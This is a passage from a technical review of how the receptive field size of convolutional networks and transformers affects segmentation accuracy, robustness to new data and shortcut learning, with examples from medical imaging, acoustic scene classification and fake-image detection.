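Loos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lungs and the other structures to image contrast. Lungs are much darker than their surroundings in an X-ray, so a small neighbourhood is enough to label most pixels. A nerve in an ultrasound image doesn't differ as clearly from its surroundings, so the network has to use its shape or outline.

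They tested this explanation on artificial images of circles, triangles and squares. The 54-pixel field gave a perfect Dice score on filled shapes. When the images contained only outlines and the network had to fill them in, the same field scored 0.82 on small shapes and 0.67 on large ones. The network can't tell that a pixel in the middle of an outlined circle lies inside it unless the field reaches the line. Small outlines, about 169 pixels across, needed a field of 100 to 146 pixels, and large ones, about 242 pixels across, needed 146 to 204.

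To relate the field to the size of the object, Loos and colleagues defined the object rate:

$$\text{object rate} = \frac{\text{area of the rectangle around the object}}{\text{area of the theoretical receptive field}}$$

They found that Dice tends to fall as this ratio rises, and that the best receptive field is usually slightly smaller than the object. The medical results fit this rule only loosely. The nerve was about 159 pixels across but needed a field twice that width. The kidneys were listed as 101 pixels wide and needed a field about three times that width. However, the published object rates imply a rectangle about 240 to 280 pixels across, perhaps because it encloses both kidneys. Contrast and the distance to useful landmarks probably matter as well as size.

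The points where the scores level off are also approximate. On the larger fetal dataset, Dice kept rising well beyond 204 pixels. On the thyroid dataset, it fell from 0.71 at 230 pixels to 0.67 at 412, then rose to 0.75 at 486. A difference of a few points between two neighbouring sizes therefore means little.

Loos and colleagues repeated the tests with attention gates, which scale down features from regions that seem irrelevant. The gates helped most when the receptive field was narrow. On the larger fetal dataset, they raised Dice from 0.63 to 0.81 with a 100-pixel field but made no real difference with a 570-pixel one. In all these experiments, training and test images came from different patients in the same datasets, and no hospital was held out for testing.

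### Blood vessels in microscope images and retinal photographs

A blood vessel is long but narrow, so it is unclear in advance how much context a network needs to find one. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (July 2026), dos Santos Silva and Comin varied the context in two ways. They used 100 microscope images of mouse brain tissue and 40 photographs of the human retina.

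One experiment compared 160 trained U-Nets that differed in kernel width, gaps between kernel weights and amount of downsampling. Wider kernels improved the Dice score up to an average width of about 3 and then made little difference. The effective receptive field levelled off at around 20 pixels, even when the theoretical field was much larger. Removing the downsampling shrank the effective field but did not significantly lower the score.

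In the other, they cut the images into separate patches between 4 and 512 pixels wide and trained the same U-Net on each size, so the network could not use anything outside the patch. On the microscope images, the score stopped improving at 32 pixels. On the retinal photographs, it kept rising up to the largest patches, though the benefit of wide context was modest.

dos Santos Silva and Comin call the reason unclear. They suggest that the retina has a large-scale layout, with the optic disc and the main vessels in predictable places, while a microscope image of a tiny piece of brain has none. Patch borders may also play a part. In a 128-pixel patch, 29% of the pixels are within 10 pixels of an edge and so lack part of their 20-pixel neighbourhood. In a 512-pixel patch, only 8% are. But if borders were the main cause, the microscope images should have benefited from larger patches too.

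The cues inside those 20 pixels may not be reliable either. In a separate test, dos Santos Silva and Comin trained a small network to tell 9-pixel patches of vessel from 9-pixel patches of background in the microscope images. Removing differences in brightness lowered accuracy more than shuffling the pixels. After both changes, the network still scored above 75%, against 50% for guessing, and they could not say which cues it was using. Brightness can vary with staining and equipment, so a network that depends on it may fail on images from another laboratory, even if its receptive field is narrow. The researchers did not test this, as they trained and tested each network on images from the same dataset.

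### Finer patches or wider windows in transformers

For transformers, "context length" usually means the number of patches that an attention layer processes together. Smaller patches and wider attention windows both increase this number, but only wider windows let a layer combine information from a larger region of the image.

*A Study on Context Length and Efficient Transformers for Biomedical Image Analysis* (Hooper and Xue, 2025) tested the two separately on six tasks. Two were segmentation (retinal vessels and abdominal organs), two were denoising (microscope images and cardiac MRI videos), and two were classification (collapsed lungs in X-rays and blood clots in CT scans of the lungs).

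Smaller patches improved the performance of ViT and Swin by providing finer detail rather than wider context. For ViT, whose attention covers the whole image, patch widths ranged from 32 pixels to as little as 4, and the smallest patches gave the best result on every task. In classification, the average improvement from the largest to the smallest patches was 4.9%. Halving Swin's patch width from 4 pixels to 2 improved performance by 8.7% on average.

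Widening Swin's attention window from 4 to 16 patches made little difference to segmentation and classification, and sometimes lowered the score. The exception was cardiac MRI denoising, which improved by 11.4%. Hooper and Xue point out that these inputs are videos, so a wider window includes more frames of the same structure, and combining several noisy views of it is an effective way to remove noise.

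Swin may still need wide context, because it merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. In the standard design with three merging steps, a window that spans 8 pixels in the early layers spans 64 in the last ones, and the shifting windows spread information further.

Hooper and Xue's tests of two alternatives to attention, Hyena and MambaVision, suggest that Swin's window shifts matter. In Swin, they had to run both without shifting, and both did worse than attention on classification, by 7% and 12%. In ViT, which has no windows, both did slightly better than attention. On segmentation, dropping the shifts lowered performance by less than 1%.

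Dos Santos Silva and Comin say that convolutional networks remain effective for segmentation. They cite, among other evidence, *nnU-Net Revisited*, a 2024 paper by Isensee, Wald and colleagues that calls for stricter validation in 3D segmentation. Their own finding of a 20-pixel effective field fits that view for vessels, but they did not train a transformer, so their results don't show whether one would do better. Hooper and Xue did not compare their transformers with convolutional networks, and they drew training and test patients from the same datasets.

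### Measurements across the whole image

Some diagnoses are defined by comparing distant parts of an image. Radiologists check for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest on an X-ray. In adults, a ratio above about 0.5 usually counts as enlarged. A 33-pixel patch is too small to contain either width.

A BagNet could still approximate the comparison by using areas. Suppose that every patch of heart adds 1 point to the score and every patch of lung subtracts $c$ points. The total is positive when

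$$N_{\text{heart}} - c\,N_{\text{lung}} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{N_{\text{heart}}}{N_{\text{lung}}} > c$$

where $N$ is the number of patches of each kind. This is a rough substitute, because a deep breath enlarges the lungs and lowers the ratio. It also requires the network to recognise each patch on its own. The middle of the heart is a fairly uniform light area that may look much like the abdomen below it. As with the outlined shapes, the field would have to reach an edge.

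Left-right asymmetry is harder for a BagNet to detect. Suppose each lung is either clear or cloudy, and the label is "asymmetric" when exactly one is cloudy. A BagNet cannot solve this task, for the same reason that it cannot compare two coloured markers in opposite corners. In practice, cloudiness is itself a sign of disease, so a BagNet can detect most one-sided disease by adding up the cloudy patches. But it would also label two cloudy lungs "asymmetric", because they would score higher than one. A hidden layer after the pooling step could fix this without a wide receptive field, by learning that "asymmetric" means about half of the lung area is cloudy.

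Telling organs apart by position is a third case. A patch from inside the left kidney looks much like one from inside the right, so the network needs either a receptive field that reaches a landmark such as the liver or an extra input that gives the coordinates. Hooper and Xue's CT task of separating nine abdominal organs comes closest to measuring this. The width of the attention window made little difference there, but Swin combines distant patches in its deeper layers anyway, so the result does not show that local features are enough.

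Hooper and Xue, Loos and colleagues, and Pawlowski and Glocker did not test cardiomegaly or asymmetry, so the argument for wide context in those tasks is based on arithmetic. The strongest experimental evidence for wide context comes from brain age error, Dice scores for low-contrast organs and the denoising of cardiac videos.

### Retinal screening in other countries

Images from a new source are a better test of wide-field and narrow-field networks, because training and test images from the same source usually share its spurious features. On a same-source test, a wide-field network may score higher partly because it uses a shortcut, and a narrow-field network may match it because both use the same unreliable local cue.

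In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet with a 33-pixel receptive field and a ResNet-50 to detect early diabetic retinopathy, using photographs from a screening programme in California. The BagNet was "sparse", meaning that training penalised every non-zero patch score so that only a few patches would contribute to the diagnosis. They then tested both networks, without retraining, on ten outside datasets with about 23,000 photographs from seven countries.

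On new images from the Californian programme, the BagNet had an accuracy of 90.6% and an AUC of 0.904. Djoumessi and colleagues report that it performed similarly on the outside datasets, and comparably to ResNet-50. The narrow receptive field therefore reduced performance little when the data changed, but it did not clearly make the model more robust. That may be because retinal photographs contain few misleading long-range cues. They show one organ in a standard view, without the chest drains and metal markers that can appear in chest X-rays.

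Performance was low on the datasets from Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute this to poor image quality in the Paraguayan photographs and large variations in brightness in the Emirati ones. Both problems affect small patches as much as whole images, so a narrow receptive field does not protect against them.

The mix of patients can also lower accuracy, even if the network works as well as before. In the Californian test, the BagNet detected 71% of diseased eyes and cleared 98% of healthy ones. Only 5% of the Emirati photographs show healthy eyes, so the same two rates would give an accuracy of 72% there.

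Djoumessi and colleagues also checked which parts of the image the BagNet relied on. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 of the Californian photographs, and 96% of the patches with the strongest evidence for disease contained a marked lesion. This is more direct evidence than accuracy that the network had learned a core feature, because a BagNet computes its decision from its patch scores. But the check covered only the strongest patches, so weaker ones may still have added evidence from the background.

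## Does a smaller receptive field help on new data in audio and fake-image detection?

Networks with restricted receptive fields have mostly beaten standard ones on recordings from new places and on images from generators not seen in training. The size of the receptive field explains only part of this advantage. In one comparison of fake-image detectors, small crops helped only when each crop had its own training loss. In both audio and fake-image detection, large pre-trained networks that process the whole input have also outperformed restricted ones.

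### Classifying places by sound

Acoustic scene classification means identifying a type of place, such as a park or a city centre, from a short recording. The usual input is a spectrogram, in which each pixel gives the energy in one frequency band during one short time window. *The Receptive Field as a Regularizer in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, 2019) used 256 bands and about 43 time windows per second. At that resolution, a receptive field 135 pixels wide and high covers about three seconds of sound and half of the frequency bands.

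They wanted to know why ResNet and DenseNet, two deep designs that did very well on photographs, did no better on sound than the older and shallower VGG design. They suspected that the deeper networks' receptive fields were too large, so they reduced them to match the 135 pixels of a successful VGG-style network. The data came from DCASE, a series of challenges in sound recognition:

| DCASE year | Test recordings | ResNet | ResNet, restricted | DenseNet | DenseNet, restricted |
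|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Similar to training | 83.2% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| 2017 | Made at a later time | 67.2% | 71.7% | 63.5% | 72.2% |
| 2018 | New locations | 71.1% | 77.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

The restricted networks also beat the VGG-style network, which scored 74.6% on the 2018 data. The restricted ResNet in the table kept all its layers, with 1×1 kernels in the later ones, and a version with those layers removed did about as well. (The DenseNet comparison is less clean, because Koutini and colleagues also changed its depth and width.)

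They argue that receptive field size matters more when test recordings differ from training recordings. The gains in percentage points were larger in 2017 and 2018, but the networks also made more errors in those years, which left more room for improvement. Restricting the receptive field removed 20%, 14% and 23% of the ResNet's errors in the three years, and 15%, 24% and 17% of the DenseNet's. By that measure, it helped about as much on similar recordings as on different ones.

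### Which receptive field works best?

Koutini and colleagues (2021) varied the receptive field from 23 to 551 pixels on the 2018 data. Accuracy was at least 76% between about 50 and 200 pixels and highest between about 100 and 200. A ResNet with an 87-pixel field scored 77.9%, and a DenseNet with a 103-pixel field scored 78.1%. Networks with the smallest fields did badly because they could not fit even the training data well. Widening the field always lowered the training loss, but beyond about 200 pixels the test loss began to rise.

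The receptive field's frequency range mattered more than its length in time. In the 2019 experiments, when the frequency range stayed at 135 pixels, lengthening the field in time made little difference once it was long enough. Widening the frequency range lowered accuracy. Koutini and colleagues suggest that a network with access to all frequencies overfits to particular sounds in the training recordings, and that those sounds may differ in some frequency bands in the test recordings. A range of less than 55 pixels was too narrow, although a long field in time partly made up for it.

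Filter damping, which weakens the outer weights of each kernel, made the choice of field size matter less. With damping along the frequency axis, accuracy stayed at 76% or more for fields up to about 450 pixels, compared with 200 without it. At a well-chosen field size, damping improved accuracy only slightly. Koutini, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Complexity Models for Acoustic Scene Classification Based on Receptive Field Regularization*, report an increase from 78.52% to 79.15% on the 2018 data.

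The best receptive field size also depends on the training procedure. On the 2019 challenge data, Koutini and colleagues' best ResNet under ordinary training had an 87-pixel field. When they trained on blends of two clips, the best size was 71 pixels, and accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.9%.

In music tagging too, the harm from a wide receptive field depends on how the network is trained. In *Receptive-Field Regularized CNNs for Music Classification and Tagging* (Koutini, Eghbal-Zadeh and colleagues, 2020), ordinary networks recognised instruments and tagged mood best with receptive fields of roughly 40 to 100 pixels. Wider fields did much less harm with Shake-Shake, which randomly reweights parallel branches during training. This suggests that much of the harm comes from general overfitting, which other methods can also reduce.

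### Were the test cities really new?

The 2018 training and test clips come from different locations in the same six cities, according to *A multi-device dataset for urban acoustic scene classification* (2018), which documents the recordings. The 2021 paper describes the test clips as coming from cities and countries absent from training, but the amounts of audio it gives match the same-city split. The accuracy curve therefore measures performance at new locations, which is an easier test than new cities.

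The 2019 challenge did report separate scores for new cities. CP_ResNet, the adjustable network described earlier, entered with an 87-pixel field:

| Entry | Cities in the training data | New cities | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, nine models | 86.7% | 77.9% | 8.8 |
| CP_ResNet, averaged over four training splits | 84.8% | 78.5% | 6.3 |
| CP_ResNet, single model | 84.2% | 75.8% | 8.4 |
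| Third place, eight models | 83.8% | 76.5% | 7.3 |

The averaged CP_ResNet scored best in new cities, although the winning entry used more models and special methods for adapting to new cities. The single CP_ResNet lost almost as much accuracy as the winner did, so averaging probably accounts for part of the advantage. The table also lacks a wide-field version of CP_ResNet, which is needed to isolate the effect of the receptive field.

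### Audio transformers with more training data

In *Efficient Training of Audio Transformers with Patchout* (2021), Koutini, Schlüter and colleagues switched to a transformer, PaSST. It uses global attention, so its receptive field covers the whole spectrogram. They started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, trained it on about 1.9 million YouTube clips from the AudioSet collection, and fine-tuned it for each task.

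The test set of the 2020 scene data includes recording devices absent from training. PaSST reached 76.3% on it, compared with 73.7% for the convolutional networks that had won the challenge. In instrument recognition, PaSST had an average precision of 0.843, compared with 0.831 for the best network with a restricted receptive field. Average precision measures how well a model's scores rank positive examples above negative ones.

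Patchout randomly drops parts of the spectrogram during training. Koutini and colleagues based it partly on their earlier finding that small receptive fields help. Patchout improved results on AudioSet and sped up training, but using it while fine-tuning on the scene data lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 75.6%.

PaSST's results show that a network with a wide receptive field can perform well on new devices. They do not show that a wide field is better in itself, because PaSST also had far more training data than the restricted networks and a different architecture. Koutini and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that very deep convolutional networks worked well when trained on 70 million clips, and that the overfitting appeared on smaller datasets.

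Testing on recordings from unfamiliar devices is still standard. In the development data for the *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025) task, three simulated devices appear only in the test set. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses PaSST to extract features for the same problem.

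### Detecting fake faces from small patches

A fake-image detector has to work on images from generators that did not exist when it was trained. In *What makes fake images detectable?*, Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) expected that errors in the overall structure of a face would differ between generators, while small errors in hair or skin would be more similar. They kept only the first few blocks of standard networks, which limited the receptive field, and added a layer that classified each patch as real or fake. They trained with a separate loss for each patch and classified the whole image by averaging the patch probabilities.

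They trained the detectors on faces from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to make images by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. They then tested the detectors on other generators, including one based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions instead of a neural network. The last two columns also use a different collection of real faces. Scores are average precision in percent, and guessing would give about 50:

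| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | StyleGAN | Gaussian mixture | StyleGAN, other faces | StyleGAN2, other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, 1 block | 19 | 98.7 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| Xception, 2 blocks | 43 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Xception, 3 blocks | 91 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Xception, 4 blocks | 187 | 100.0 | 42.8 | 95.9 | 90.6 |
| Xception, 5 blocks | 263 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 93.1 | 89.1 |
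| Full Xception | Whole image | 99.8 | 41.0 | 85.7 | 74.3 |

The truncated networks clearly did better than the full Xception on the other faces. But one of them had a 263-pixel receptive field, which covered most of the face in these 299-pixel-wide images, and it still beat the full network by 7 and 15 points. Something besides a narrow view must have helped, perhaps the separate loss for each patch or the smaller number of weights.

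The Gaussian mixture results seem to favour narrow fields strongly. Chai and colleagues added weights to the 43-pixel network without widening its field, and it still scored 91.5%, so having few weights did not explain its high score. But the result depended on how they prepared the training images. With randomly resized crops, the 263-pixel network scored 92.8% and the 43-pixel network scored 56.8%.

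Training on blurred and compressed images also helped whole-image detectors. One such network scored 90.5% and 85.3% in the last two columns, not far below the truncated networks.

Chai and colleagues found that small differences in file handling could make a detector look much better than it was. When they processed real and fake images identically, a full ResNet-18 had an average precision of 64.8% on StyleGAN and 54.7% on the Gaussian mixture. Both scores rose to 100% when they saved real and fake images in different formats, because the format difference was present in both training and testing. They therefore used identical processing in the main experiments.

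### A new family of generators

By 2023, many generators used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested whether detectors trained on ProGAN images could recognise images from these newer models. One whole-image ResNet-50 correctly labelled 99.6% of real photographs but only 3% of the fakes from a latent diffusion model. It had learned to recognise traces typical of GANs and labelled images without them as real.

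They also retrained Chai's patch detectors on ProGAN images of many kinds of object and scene. The table averages their accuracy figures over six GANs, including ProGAN, and over eight test sets from diffusion models and DALL-E mini, which builds an image piece by piece:

| Detector | GANs | Other generators |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image (better of two versions) | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Truncated ResNet-50, patches | 74.4% | 71.6% |
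| Truncated Xception, patches | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| CLIP transformer, fine-tuned | 71.3% | 51.7% |
| CLIP transformer, frozen, with a new final layer | 95.3% | 82.0% |

The patch detectors did worse than the ResNet-50 on GANs but about 13 points better on the other generators. Restricting the receptive field therefore made the detectors less dependent on the traces of one generator family, but it didn't make them reliable. Ojha and colleagues suggest that patches may be enough for faces, which all look fairly similar, but not for varied natural scenes.

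The two CLIP rows show that the receptive field was not the main problem. Both detectors use the same transformer with global attention. Fine-tuning it on ProGAN images reduced accuracy on the other generators almost to chance. When Ojha and colleagues kept its pre-trained features fixed, it did better than the patch detectors on most generators. The pre-trained features could represent many differences between images, but fine-tuning favoured the GAN traces that were enough to fit the training set.

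### Patch detectors in 2025 and 2026

Patch-based detection is now common enough that a 2025 review, *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images*, treats it as a separate group of methods. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested a simple version in *Look Closer* (2026). They cut images into 64-pixel squares, trained an ordinary network to label each square and averaged the probabilities. In an earlier test on faces, a single random square covering 6% of the image gave 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the whole image.

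For the main test, they trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured average accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark with eight sets of generated images, including one from the training generator. They also trained some networks on the same kind of crops but with a single loss for the whole image, based on the average of the patch scores:

| Network | Whole image | Crops, one loss per image | Crops, one loss per crop |
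|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Xception | 79.4% | 80.2% | 95.2% |
| Swin | 77.8% | 77.7% | 93.6% |

Cropping alone made almost no difference. With one loss per image, a few easy crops can make the average prediction correct, which leaves little gradient for the other crops. A separate loss for each crop requires the network to predict the label from every crop. This may also explain why Chai's 263-pixel network did so well.

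Some of the improvement came from keeping finer detail. Whole-image networks usually receive a shrunken copy of the image, and shrinking removes small traces left by the image generator. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images before cropping them, the ResNet-50 scored 85.2%, about halfway between the whole-image result and the best result.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues chose the best ResNet-50 model by its score on the test data and no longer knew how they had selected the others, so they warn against treating the differences as fair measurements. GenImage also dates from 2023 and contains no images from current generators.

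The detectors do worse on harder images. On a second benchmark, JPEG compression lowered the Swin detector's accuracy from 93.4% to 80.7%. On Chameleon, a collection of high-quality fakes, the best version, again meaning the one that scored highest on the test images, detected only 38% of the generated images while correctly labelling 97% of the real ones.

Newer methods also change the training data. Developers usually collect real and fake images separately, and *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that the two sets then differ in content, format and resolution. Some patch-based methods replace parts of a real photograph with generated reconstructions and label each part as real or generated. Both kinds of patch then come from the same picture, so a difference in subject matter no longer reveals the label.

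### Local signals in changing surroundings

A restricted receptive field suits both audio and fake-image detection because much of the useful signal fits inside a small region and recurs across the input, while the larger pattern varies between recording locations or generators. A network can therefore ignore much of the larger pattern and still have enough evidence to predict the label.

The experiments support the first part of this explanation better than the second. Accurate predictions from limited regions show that those regions contain enough information. But none of these studies changed only the large-scale pattern and measured how the networks responded. The rise in audio test loss with wider receptive fields could come from a misleading pattern that changes between places, or from having too few recordings for so many possible features.

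"Local" also means different things in audio and fake-image detection. The best audio fields covered roughly 40% to 80% of the frequency bands and two to five seconds of sound, while Chai's 43-pixel field covered about 2% of a face image's area. A field covering such a small share of a recording would be too small to classify a street by its sound.

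## When does a narrow receptive field leave shortcuts in place or make them worse?

A narrow receptive field can block a shortcut only if the network needs a wider view to detect the spurious feature than to detect the core feature. Many spurious features need a narrower view instead. Surface texture, compression traces and scanner noise can be detected in patches a few pixels wide, and a network restricted to such patches may have little else to learn from. Some robustness research therefore starts from the view that networks rely too much on small patches, and tries to make them use more of the image.

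### Texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues gave this diagnosis its best-known test in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. If a network names the shape's class for $n_s$ images and the texture's class for $n_t$, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

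People recognize objects mostly by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.22 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.06 for BagNet-33, whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide. By this measure, a narrow field makes shortcut learning worse, because it can hold a patch of elephant skin but usually not the outline of an elephant.

### Penalising features that predict from a small patch

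Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, attached a small side classifier to an early layer of a convolutional network. At each of the layer's $N$ positions, the side classifier tries to predict the image's label from the features there, which depend on only a small patch. The rest of the network trains to minimise

$$L_{\text{main}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{side},i}$$

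where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_{\text{side},i}$ is the side classifier's loss at position $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign rewards the early layers for making the side classifier fail. The network then has to find evidence that appears only when it combines patches. Wang and colleagues first trained each network normally and added the penalty afterwards.

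| Test | Ordinary network | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with altered colour or texture | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| PACS, average over four picture styles | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| PACS, sketches only | 54.0% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% | 13.1% |

In PACS, the network trains on three styles (out of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and takes its test on the fourth. The gain was largest on sketches, the only style without colour. (The PACS baseline comes from an earlier paper, and the text of Wang and colleagues' paper puts the average gain at about 2%, less than the table implies.)

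Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On these drawings, the penalty corrected 1,617 of the original network's wrong answers but made 1,098 of its correct answers wrong. The original network had mistaken an Afghan hound for a mop, probably because of its fur. With the penalty, the network mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles.

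Wang and colleagues warn that the penalty can lower accuracy on familiar data when small patterns really indicate the label. It might remove the features that identify cancer on a tissue slide.

Their opening example is a background shortcut. Photographers tend to find sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. The sea fills much of the picture, but a small patch is enough to recognise it, so the penalty discourages this shortcut. A narrow receptive field does not, because patches of sea still add to the sea turtle score.

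### Training a network to differ from a narrow one

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) used a narrow network as an example of what to avoid. Its method, ReBias, trains two classifiers together. The narrow one classifies from small patches, and the main one is penalized when its features are statistically dependent on those of the narrow one. For photographs, the main network was a ResNet-18 with a 435-pixel receptive field, and the narrow one was a BagNet with a 43-pixel field.

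They first tested ReBias on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour in nearly all the training images, while the test images had random colours. The narrow network used only 1×1 kernels, so it could learn colour but not shape. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code and added weaker correlations:

| Training images with the usual colour | Ordinary network | ReBias | Ordinary network, repeated | ReBias, repeated |
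|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 95% | not tested | not tested | 96.9% | 96.5% |

ReBias helped only when fewer than about 1% of the training images broke the correlation. With more exceptions, ordinary training learned the digits' shapes anyway, as we would expect from the earlier results on fixed shares of exceptions. Chakraborty and Das describe their reproduced results as within 1% of the originals. But when 99.7% of the training images followed the correlation, their ordinary network did much better than the original one, so ReBias gained 13 points instead of 31.

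On photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, ReBias raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%. It also raised a second score, which gives more weight to unusual combinations of class and texture, from 88.8% to 90.5%. That score is a weak test of texture bias, however, because it was 2.0 points below ordinary accuracy for the ResNet-18 and only 1.8 points below for the BagNet, which can hardly use anything except small patterns. On ImageNet-A, the set of unusually hard photographs, ReBias raised accuracy from 24.9% to 29.6%.

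Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the photograph results because the gradients grew out of control after the first pass through the data. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batch size of 128, so they used 16. The failure may therefore be better evidence about the method's stability than about whether it works.

### Shape and texture by receptive field

Later work has questioned the test used to conclude that networks rely on texture more than shape. Kim and colleagues found that people could identify the shape in 78% of the style-transfer images but the texture in only 42%. What is meant to be pure texture often contains pieces of outline. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% correct on shape and 2% on texture has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

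They therefore built separate images for the two cues. For ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, they drew the object's contours in white on black. For ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class among all its classes, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. A network's sensitivity is its average score.

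| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-11 | 150 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| VGG-19 | 268 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The standard ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. Across the convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rose with receptive field size (rank correlation 0.94) and texture sensitivity fell (−0.91). Kim and colleagues caution that these correlations do not prove causation. The last two networks both have receptive fields wider than the image, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as depth.

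The most informative comparison is between ResNet-50 and the BagNets derived from it. Going from ResNet-50 to BagNet-33 more than halves shape sensitivity and raises texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.80, even though BagNet-33 is less accurate overall. Part of this difference may come from the test images, because rearranging patches has little effect on a network that ignores their arrangement but may give ResNet-50 images unlike those it was trained on.

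In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of form rather than whole outlines. Kim and colleagues criticise that method because it failed to detect the effect of training designed to increase the use of shape, but they agree that ResNet-50 does not depend heavily on texture. The original claim of texture bias was therefore probably too strong for standard networks, though it describes BagNets much better.

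Burgert and colleagues also found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape and medical models on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Pushing every network towards shape would therefore suit some of these tasks badly.

### Camera and compression traces

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) explain why vision models pick up the traces of cameras and image processing described earlier. In the training data, certain subjects tend to appear with certain camera settings. For example, in a huge collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

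To test this, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one. With no correlation, a classifier could barely identify the JPEG setting from the trained network's features. As the correlation grew, the setting became easier to predict from the features, and compression interfered more with object recognition. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to predict, although the researchers had not manipulated them. The network had evidently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

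They did not vary the receptive field, but the way JPEG works suggests that narrowing it would not help. JPEG compresses an image in blocks 8 pixels wide, so unless the image is later resized, even BagNet-9's 9-pixel windows always contain a border between blocks that the network could use as a signal.

Changing the training images worked better. Blurring them reduced sensitivity to compression and other processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Blurring, converting to greyscale and varying the colours together greatly reduced both. That combination could remove useful information in medicine, where colour and fine texture are often core features. The traces left by processing and cameras can also be useful evidence, for example for detecting generated images.

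### Scanner strength and image orientation

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created strong shortcuts in real breast MRI scans. The task was to decide whether a slice contained a tumour. In one version of the dataset, all the training and validation slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all those without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. In another, the slices with tumours were one way up and the rest were the other way up. The test patients were a random sample in which neither field strength nor orientation was linked to tumours.

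| Link to the label in training | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | Transformer, validation | Transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 150 training patients | 71% | 77% | 75% | 79% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

The networks relied almost entirely on scanner strength or orientation, whichever was linked to the tumour label, instead of detecting tumours. Ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result. But the link had no exceptions in training, so the experiment shows how easily networks detect these two signals, not how much harm a weaker, natural correlation would do.

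For receptive fields, scanner strength is probably the local feature and orientation the global one, the reverse of how Won and colleagues label them. They call scanner strength global because it affects the whole image, and orientation local because it changes only the arrangement of structures. But scanner strength changes noise and sharpness, which a network can estimate from a small patch almost anywhere, even though people can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. Flipping a slice leaves the tissue unchanged, and many small patches look equally plausible either way up. A narrow field would therefore leave the scanner shortcut in place but might weaken the orientation shortcut, though perhaps not remove it, since a patch at the skin shows which side the air is on. Won and colleagues tested only networks with wide fields.

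### Training networks to ignore everything outside a mask

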